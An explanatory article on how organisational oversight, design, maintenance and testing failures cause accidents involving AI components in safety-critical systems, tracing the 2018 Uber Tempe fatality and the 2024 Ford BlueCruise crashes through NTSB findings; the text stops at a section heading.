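# Oversight, design, maintenance and testing as causes of accidents with AI in safety-critical systems

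## Safety-critical systems, AI components and the kinds of accident cause

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage. Examples in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) range from anti-lock brakes and flight controls to ventilators, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. For decades such systems relied mostly on fixed-rule automation, which is software or circuitry that follows rules engineers wrote in advance. A growing number now also contain an AI component, meaning a part (usually a model trained on data) that perceives, predicts or decides. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples, so no written rule specifies how it will respond to a pedestrian in a carnival costume or a scan from a new machine.

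When a system of this kind hurts someone, people tend to suspect the operator. The operator is the person who was using or supervising the system at the time, such as a driver, a pilot, a clinician or a test driver in a prototype. Operator error is an act or omission by that person, during use, that contributes to the accident. Many other people influenced the system before the operator used it. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, lists software developers, data scientists, regulators, service providers and suppliers among them. Their failures fall roughly into four kinds: organisational oversight, design, maintenance and testing.

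"Safety" has a narrow meaning in this field. The National Academies limit it to physical harm to people or property, whereas public debate about AI safety also covers privacy, fairness and economic inequality. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* adopts a definition of an accident as an undesired and unplanned, "but not necessarily unexpected", event that results in a loss. The definition covers events that somebody expected, as was the case in many disasters.

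### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road 45 metres ahead. A camera records the scene, and a perception model labels part of the image as a pedestrian, with a confidence score. Tracking software then waits, say, half a second to confirm that the detection persists from frame to frame, because braking for false detections such as shadows would risk rear-end collisions. A planning program calculates that the two paths will cross and requests full braking. The brake controller needs another 0.2 seconds to build pressure before the car begins to slow. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, uses the labels perception, cognition (decision-making) and action for these functions.

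A hospital monitor works in much the same way up to the last step. A sensor measures the patient's pulse, a model estimates the risk of collapse, and software sounds an alarm if the estimate crosses a threshold. The last step, responding to the alarm, depends on a nurse.

People shaped every step of this. Designers chose the camera, the training examples, the score that counts as a detection and the half-second wait. They also specified the operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, patients or other circumstances the system is designed for (in driving, the "operational design domain"). Testers carried out verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is safe and fit for its real use. Engineers summarise these two checks as "did we build the system right?" and "did we build the right system?" (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026,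 *Unsafe at any AUC*).

Once the car is on the road, technicians clean and realign the camera. Engineers send out new software and watch for drift, a model's loss of accuracy because the world or the incoming data has changed since training. Managers approve each release, and regulators decide what evidence to require. If a safety defect is found, the manufacturer may have to carry out a recall, a formal correction that for software can be an over-the-air update.

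The driver's role depends on the type of automation. Partial automation (Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. Cars with partial automation often have driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to detect whether the driver is paying attention. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for.

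The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (2024) treats the role of the AI component in its application as a major determinant of the risk. For example, an image classifier that misses one pedestrian in a thousand would be good enough for sorting photographs but could be lethal in a self-driving car.

### Active failures and latent conditions

The usual vocabulary for connecting all these people with an accident comes from the psychologist James Reason, who in *Human error* (2000) pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and its victims, and each has holes that keep opening, shutting and moving about. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through them all.

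Reason gave two origins for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse drawing up the wrong dose or a driver looking away. Latent conditions are weaknesses that somebody created earlier, often far from the accident, and they do harm only when circumstances trigger them. Reason believed that nearly all adverse events involve both. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels at which the barriers can fail: unsafe acts, the preconditions for unsafe acts, supervisory factors and organisational influences.

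Operator error belongs to the level of unsafe acts. The other causes mostly belong to higher levels, but they do not match the levels exactly. For example, a technician who mounts a radar sensor two degrees out of alignment commits an unsafe act and also leaves a latent condition for everyone who later drives the car.

Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, recalls her time as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. One lesson she draws from self-driving cars in *Deploying AI* is that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation. In Reason's terms, automation exchanges some active failures for latent conditions. Unlike a driver's misjudgement of a gap, which happens once in one car, a programmer's misjudgement goes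 out to every car that runs the software and stays there until someone finds it.

Looking for latent conditions after an accident is risky because investigators always find some. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter on incident reporting, warns of hindsight bias: investigators who know that a company had a severe accident readily infer that its attitude to safety was poor. Its example is a fire on the ship Aurora Australis, where a fuel line split and diesel reached hot turbochargers. The company had fitted flexible fuel hoses without seeking approval from the maritime authority, but it had also repeatedly tried to fix the failures in its fuel pipes, which suggests that it cared about safety. An earlier decision should be called a cause only if a different decision would probably have prevented the accident or made it less severe, and showing this takes more evidence than the fact that the decision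 looks bad in hindsight.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. In her view, an accident means that the controls on a hazardous process were inadequate, and it can happen even when no part has broken.

The braking car shows how this can happen. In this invented example, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its model detects a pedestrian 45 metres away. It covers 10 metres during the half-second wait and another 4 while brake pressure builds. Stopping from speed v at constant deceleration a takes a further v²/2a, which is about 33 metres at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The total is a little over 47 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian at roughly 19 km/h. This could happen even if the model was only required to detect pedestrians at 45 metres, the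 tracking software was required to wait half a second, and the brakes performed exactly as their supplier promised. An engineer who inspected the parts one at a time would pass them all. The hazard came from the total stopping distance, which nobody was responsible for calculating.

Leveson's method for finding such hazards in advance is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and relies on a model of the process's state. The planning program controls the brakes. Under partial automation, the driver nominally controls the planning program. At higher levels, the company controls what its engineers release, and the regulator controls the company, using incident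 reports as feedback.

For every command, the analysts ask how it could become unsafe. It might be missing when the situation requires it, or given when it would cause harm. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, and a continuous command might stop too soon or last too long. In the example, the request to brake comes too late. Finally, the analysts look for the causes, such as missing feedback or an incorrect model of the process, and write requirements to prevent them.

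Several researchers have applied this approach to AI. Roel Dobbe, in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must include the context of use and the institutions around it. His summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that a well-performing model is insufficient for safety and sometimes unnecessary. A mediocre pedestrian detector may be safe enough, for example, in a vehicle that never exceeds walking pace. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt STPA to AI. They argue that current methods examine training data or models in isolation and so miss hazards that arise between components or from the way a company organises development.

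### The dispute over chance

Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson. They call the Swiss cheese model an older conception in which "failure is assumed to be random", and argue that risk depends on how a system is put together. They therefore favour placing defences where the structure creates danger or, better still, redesigning the system so that the danger does not arise. They accordingly use "AI system" broadly, to include data pipelines, interfaces, procurement, review procedures and staff incentives.

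Suppose that two barriers each fail once in a hundred dangerous encounters. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 encounters. If a single cause makes both fail, they can fail together once in a hundred, which is a hundred times as often. Such shared causes are common enough. For example, a company that is late with a product may cut short the hazard analysis, the test programme and the training of operators in the same month. Kroll and colleagues complain that organisations often multiply small probabilities of component failure as if the failures were independent, and then ignore the tiny result.

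Their best illustration is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a rubber seal failed in the cold. Engineers had repeatedly warned that launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed would raise the risk, but pressure at both NASA and its contractor led them to launch anyway. Several people already knew about the weakness, and cold weather was enough to turn it into an accident.

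The criticism is fair to a common reading of Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on how health professionals understand the metaphor, describes the holes as ones that "open and close at random", and Reason encourages this reading when he writes of holes that momentarily line up. But his latent conditions include poor management decisions and flawed technological design, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* points out, and neither of those is a chance event. The Challenger accident can easily be described in Reason's terms, with the seal as the latent condition and the cold as the trigger.

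The Swiss cheese model does fall short for the braking car, because nobody could have found a hole by examining any single slice. An analyst can say afterwards that the "integration" slice had a hole only because the control analysis has already revealed the mismatch. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Swiss cheese with the domino model of the 1930s as a chain-of-event model, and warns that the assumptions in any accident model shape how an analysis is done and therefore its results. Investigators who expect a series of failed barriers, for example, will tend to look for barriers.

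None of this shows that organisations which adopt Leveson's methods have fewer accidents. Kroll and colleagues argue from a selection of well-known disasters, which can show that a pattern exists but is a poor way to measure how much a method helps. The Swiss cheese model is also still useful, because it shifts attention from the individual to the system and is easy to understand. Ronald Westrum, a safety expert, told a US advisory committee in 2000 that it had become "the common language" for complex accidents. Cummings's slides in *Are we there yet?* still use a version, the "Embedded AI Swiss Cheese Model", to present the safety of self-driving cars. The model works well as a prompt to ask what lay behind the last human act, but it is a bad guide for calculating risk or for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts that are each working properly.

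### The four causes and operator error

The table gives working definitions. The examples are invented.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational oversight | Managers, boards, buyers or regulators fail to set, check or enforce a safety requirement | A manager releases new driving software without the hazard analysis that company rules demand |
| Design | Choices about what the system senses, how it responds or what it asks of its operator leave a hazard in place | Engineers provide no fallback for the moment when low sun blinds the only camera |
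| Maintenance | People let a working system fall out of date or out of repair, or damage it with a change | A hospital buys a new scanner, and nobody checks whether the diagnostic model still works on its images |
| Testing | Verification and validation miss a hazard, or the test itself puts people in danger | A team tests pedestrian detection only by day, and the company sells the car for use at night |
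| Operator error | An act or omission by the operator, during use, contributes to the accident | The driver of a car with partial automation reads a message and misses a stopped lorry |

Writers on AI use "oversight" for two different activities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as monitoring AI systems, recognising failures and intervening when necessary. An operator does this work while the system runs, and "human supervision" is a clearer name for it. The National Academies use "regulatory oversight" to refer to compliance obligations, certification and the agencies with legal duties to regulate safety. Organisational oversight covers both this activity and its counterpart inside companies. The distinction matters because a firm can meet a demand for "more oversight" by putting a person in the driving seat, even if nobody checks the firm itself.

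Other classifications group these causes differently. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's scheme, which *Sources of Failure* reproduces, counts both maintenance failure and inadequate quality control as organisational causes. That grouping is reasonable, since someone in the organisation decides how much to spend on maintenance. A separate maintenance category is still useful for AI components, because a model can lose accuracy while all the hardware works properly, and a company that thinks of maintenance as replacing worn parts will not notice the loss.

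One failure can also lead to another. *AI Hazard Management* (2023), a catalogue of hazards in AI development, notes that inadequate specification of the operating conditions, a design fault, also limits testing. If nobody has specified whether a car should drive in snow, testers cannot tell whether they need to test it there. At a National Academies workshop, Cummings said that the robotaxi company Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses. The gap in the training data was a design failure. Tests against the city's actual traffic might have exposed it, and a stricter review of the expansion might have led to those tests.

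An accident can have several causes, and official investigators often rank them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate or assign legal liability, states a probable cause and then lists contributing factors. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed failings by Uber and the state among the contributing factors.

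## The Tempe crash of 2018, traced from the road back to the company

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to Insurance Journal (2019), it was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle.

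The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators had the car's sensor logs, video of the operator and her phone records, so they could reconstruct the events to within fractions of a second.

The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which had more than 1,000 employees and kept 40 test cars in Tempe. Its system drove it along routes that Uber had mapped in advance, while an employee in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over in an emergency. On the night of the crash, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit.

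### The last six seconds

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended partly on the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and its goal, which the software inferred from its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would probably continue along the lane. When an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other" and assumed that it was standing still.

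The table condenses the log that the NTSB published.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
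| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency begins and the software withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
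| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, but the software never combined her positions into a single path, because each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object. Until a second and a half before impact, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way, so it did not plan to avoid her. The car slowed slightly near the end only because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction.

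Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking at a rate (called jerk) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software withheld braking for one second, a pause known as action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no sound alerted them when it began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

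When that second ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. Braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the operator heard the first alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had braked then, without the one-second delay and as hard as its limits allowed, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit let the braking build up only slowly. The same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph with the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash. The Volvo itself could brake at about 9 metres per second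 squared on that road, according to the Tempe police. That would just have stopped it in time if the brakes had acted instantly. Action suppression made the crash worse, but Uber's limits on braking removed most of the benefit that braking at that point could have had.

### The operator and her phone

The operator was a 44-year-old woman who had worked for Uber since June 2017. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

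Before setting off that evening, the operator put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., a period that covers the whole trip. From in-car video, the NTSB calculated that she was looking down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road as the crash. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to brake 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

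She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

The crash would probably have been avoided or less severe if the operator had been watching the road. Four nights later, the Tempe police drove the same car towards the spot, with an officer in dark clothes standing in for Herzberg. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres), although he was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB assumed more cautiously that an attentive driver might not notice a pedestrian until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before the impact. Even then, full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car short of Herzberg.

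The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails.

### Missing and disabled protections in the car

The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

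Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to deal with these pedestrians, but its software could not properly anticipate them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and could predict a pedestrian crossing at any point on the road. The company then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. In the simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the new version differed from the old one in several ways, the result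 doesn't show the effect of any single change. Still, software that could recognise and track a crossing pedestrian would probably have prevented the crash.

The Volvo also came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set up the car so that both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not prioritize one system's braking command over the other's if both sent one.

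Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, physically recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

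By December 2018 Uber had resolved the technical conflict between the two systems by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. If Uber had done this before testing on public roads, the crash would probably have been avoided or much less severe.

### How Uber managed its operators and its risks

When the operator began her training, each test car carried two people. The person in the driver's seat watched the road, and the other sat alongside and used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. It argued that the new tablet made recording easy enough for one person, and the change also let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, still used two people.

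The operator would have found it much harder to watch a television show for 39 minutes next to a colleague. The NTSB similarly regarded the second operator as a reminder of the first one's duties as well as an extra pair of eyes. The second operator would not necessarily have seen Herzberg, however, since part of that job was to look at a laptop.

Uber could also check on its operators by watching recordings from the camera inside each car, but managers did so only occasionally, usually after somebody had reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones. Uber's rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash before it happened.

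It is unclear whether more frequent reviews would have prevented the crash. They would have caught the operator only if she had used her phone on earlier shifts, although the risk of being caught might have deterred her. Real-time monitoring would have been far more effective. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked away seven times for at least three seconds each.

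The organisation had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Its head of operations also did the safety manager's job, without any experience in safety management. Uber did not always follow its written rules. Its drug-testing policy required tests before employment, at random and after accidents, but the company never tested this operator, even after the crash. (The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had impaired her.) Uber also admitted that it had underestimated how hard the operators' task was, according to Streetsblog USA.

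Uber's choices look poor even given what it knew at the time. This matters because such a list of failings invites hindsight bias, and Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, also warns of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. Uber had caught operators using phones, it trained them to expect pedestrians away from crossings, and it knew that its software would brake fully only if this could prevent a collision. Anyone competently assessing the risks in the autumn of 2017 would have put these facts together and asked what would happen if a single distracted operator met a pedestrian whom the software had misclassified.

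### Arizona's rules

Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested automated cars. A 2015 executive order required only that someone inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, effective 1 March 2018, required companies to send the state transport department a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. Companies that kept a person in the car only had to obey ordinary traffic laws and regulations. Uber always had an operator on board, so it never had to explain to the state how it kept that operator attentive.

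Federal policy added little oversight. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate those it received. By late 2019 it had received 16, while California alone had approved 62 companies to test automated vehicles with an operator.

Insufficient regulation clearly gave Uber more freedom, but the case that it caused the crash is weaker than the case for the other failures. If Arizona had had an approval process, an official who asked how Uber dealt with inattentive operators might have insisted on two people per car. Pennsylvania introduced similar guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash. It requires a second operator, or enhanced training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph. But California already had a permit process, and Uber was testing in San Francisco too, with the same software in every car of this model. The NTSB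 acknowledged that nobody had studied how well the states' rules worked.

The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. In May the company left Arizona, cutting about 300 jobs, as KQED reported. The rules for other companies had not changed when the NTSB published its findings in November 2019.

### Sorting the findings

The NTSB made 19 findings. In one, it ruled out the operator's qualifications, her physical condition and the mechanical state of the car as factors. In another, it found that the emergency services responded well, and in three it approved of changes Uber made afterwards. The table sorts the rest by the causes defined earlier. The answers in the last column are judgements based on the evidence above.

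| Finding | Cause | Would the crash probably have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber did not manage the risk that its software could not classify a crossing pedestrian or predict her path | Design, and organisational oversight | No |
| The software would not brake fully just to soften an impact | Design | Yes, but at a lower speed |
| Uber switched off the Volvo's warning and braking without fully replacing them | Design | No, or at a much lower speed |
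| The system was still in development, so safety depended on backups that Uber did not provide | Testing | No, if the backups had worked |
| Uber did little to counter automation complacency | Design, and organisational oversight | Probably not, with real-time monitoring |
| Uber removed the second operator | Testing, and organisational oversight | Less likely, but uncertain |
| Uber rarely checked its operators | Organisational oversight | Uncertain |
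| Uber's safety culture was inadequate | Organisational oversight | Uncertain; it acted through the other failures |
| Arizona had no approval process, and federal and other state rules were weak | Organisational oversight | Uncertain |
| The operator was looking at her phone and missed Herzberg (two findings) | Operator error | No |
| Herzberg crossed in front of the car, away from a crossing | None of the five | No |

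Maintenance played no part. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash and replaced all four tyres three days before it. Investigators found no mechanical defects, and the car's system reported no sensor faults during the trip. One street lamp just beyond the crash site was out, but investigators who visited at night found that the others gave enough light to see a pedestrian.

The removal of the second operator is hard to assign to a single category of cause. It was a staffing decision by management, and so a matter of organisational oversight, but it also changed how Uber tested its cars and what it demanded of the remaining operator. Action suppression was clearly a design choice, but it was tolerable only because Uber assumed that an attentive operator would take over. Someone who reviewed the software and the staffing separately could judge each acceptable, which is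 the kind of problem Leveson's method is meant to find.

None of the findings addresses whether Uber had tested how its software handled crossing pedestrians before using it on public roads, so the record does not show that testing missed the fault. But the road test itself was dangerous, because Uber sent out a system with known weaknesses at night and at 45 mph, with one person as the last safeguard. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two people and a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph.

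Herzberg's crossing falls outside the classification because she was not operating anything. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the NTSB thought this might have impaired her perception or judgement. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet (116 metres) away, but the reservation also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash. An automated car on a city street still has to cope with people who cross in the wrong place, as human drivers do.

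### The official ranking and the question of charges

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

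This statement covers the software's inability to recognise crossing pedestrians and the disabled Volvo system only indirectly, as risks that Uber failed to assess. Fixing either would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The statement also doesn't mention NHTSA, although the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, criticised the agency's inaction in a separate statement.

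The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasized Uber's role, calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, found the board's ranking of causes "highly surprising" from an agency that considers people poor monitors of automation.

In November 2019, shortly before the board met to determine the probable cause, Insurance Journal reported that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had not yet decided whether to bring criminal charges against the operator.

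## Organisational oversight: how companies and regulators let hazards through

Uber had a sensible ban on phones but rarely checked whether its operators obeyed it. Setting a rule is only the first of four steps in organisational oversight. Someone sets a safety requirement, such as a ban on phones or a minimum braking performance. Inspections, tests, complaints and crash reports then provide information about whether people and products meet it. Someone with authority decides how to respond, which may mean changing a product, delaying it or accepting the risk. Finally, someone enforces the decision, for example with a dismissal, a recall or a refusal to buy. These steps form a loop, because the results should lead to better requirements.

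A company uses this loop to oversee its staff, a buyer uses it to oversee suppliers, and a regulator uses it to oversee companies. Each is a controller in Leveson's sense and needs an accurate picture of what it controls. The steps in the loop also depend on each other. A regulator can't enforce a requirement that nobody has set, and a crash report is useless if it reaches only people who have no power to act on it.

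### Missing requirements

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. The crashes killed three people. Much of the analysis in the NTSB's report on the crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), concerns federal rules.

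When Ford built these cars, no federal standard set minimum performance for their automatic emergency braking, lane centring or driver monitoring. The US Department of Transportation had published four versions of a policy on automated vehicles, but they covered only Levels 3 to 5 of automation. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that automakers "are left to create and test to their own standards". She added that a car can earn five stars, the government's top safety rating, without any technology to prevent collisions.

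US regulators were slow to act on warnings about driver monitoring. In 2020, after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a performance standard for it. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA's own staff had enough expertise to write the standard alone. The agency presented early research results in November 2025 but had not produced a standard when the NTSB published its findings in March 2026. Since 2024, the European Union has required new models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and since July 2026 it has required them in all new cars.

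The lack of federal standards allowed Ford to let drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is driving, but Ford chose to offer that option. The NTSB goes a little too far in attributing this and other BlueCruise features to the lack of standards.

For both crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and did not list federal regulation among the contributing factors. In the Tempe case, by contrast, it did list Arizona's insufficient oversight. Homendy told the meeting that weak federal oversight "is leading to catastrophic outcomes", but her board's findings support the weaker claim that federal inaction left gaps in the design of these systems. Nobody has shown that a particular rule would have prevented either crash.

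### Crashes that the manufacturer had not heard about

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation. A company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. At the time of the Ford crashes, a company had to report a death within one day of learning of the crash.

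Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details. Ford then informed NHTSA of both, as the order required. A company can therefore comply with the order and still report a death a month after it occurred, because the deadline depends on when the company finds out, and nothing requires it to install equipment in its cars that would let it find out sooner.

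Ford already had much of the technology it needed. Its cars could send data to the company wirelessly, but Ford had not designed its data programmes to detect crashes, and the data did not include whether an airbag had gone off. The cars also had 911 Assist, which calls the emergency services through the driver's phone. In San Antonio it made no call, probably because nobody had switched it on. In Philadelphia it called, but the crash data sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

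The national figures suggest that other manufacturers miss crashes too. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents from data transmitted by its cars, whereas Ford learned of at most two this way. Partial automation is common outside Tesla. In a group of other large manufacturers, more than half of the 2023 cars could both centre themselves in a lane and control their speed.

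The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes. The two Ford cases support this convincingly, but we can't tell from the figures how many are missing. Tesla would have reported about 415 incidents, roughly twelve times Ford's total, even without those it learned of from transmitted data. Part of that gap may be because Tesla's customers drive more miles with the system on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect those mileages, which would make fair comparisons possible. Until NHTSA does, a manufacturer that gets better at detecting its own crashes will look more dangerous in the public database, which gives manufacturers less reason to look for them.

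### What the cars did not record

Investigators also had trouble establishing what the two cars had been doing. In San Antonio, the module that stores BlueCruise data saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police photographs and video showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards. A separate stream of data to Ford ended five and a half minutes before the impact. In Philadelphia, the module saved data from the crash, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds before impact, and the camera images had very low resolution.

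Ford had also not designed either car to record whether its speed-limit function was on. To read the data the cars did record, investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without this help, neither the NTSB nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was driving.

Nearly all new American cars contain an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed in the seconds around a crash. Federal rules specify what a recorder must store, but they do not cover partial automation. In December 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised its frequency from two readings a second to ten, without adding data on automation. Manufacturers will phase in the longer recordings between September 2028 and September 2031, according to *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash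 Data Protocols* (Haling, 2026).

The NTSB first asked for data on automation in 2017, after investigating the first fatal American crash involving partial automation, in Williston, Florida. In 2020 the NTSB classified the government's response as unacceptable. NHTSA put a possible rule on its agenda in late 2024 but removed it in 2025. The European Union, meanwhile, has required new models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, to have recorders that store the status of the car's safety systems.

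Better recorders could help prevent later crashes, although they would not have stopped either Ford from hitting a stationary car. If investigators can see from the recordings that the same system failed in the same way in ten minor collisions, a regulator can demand a correction before a fatal one.

### The recommendations and the replies

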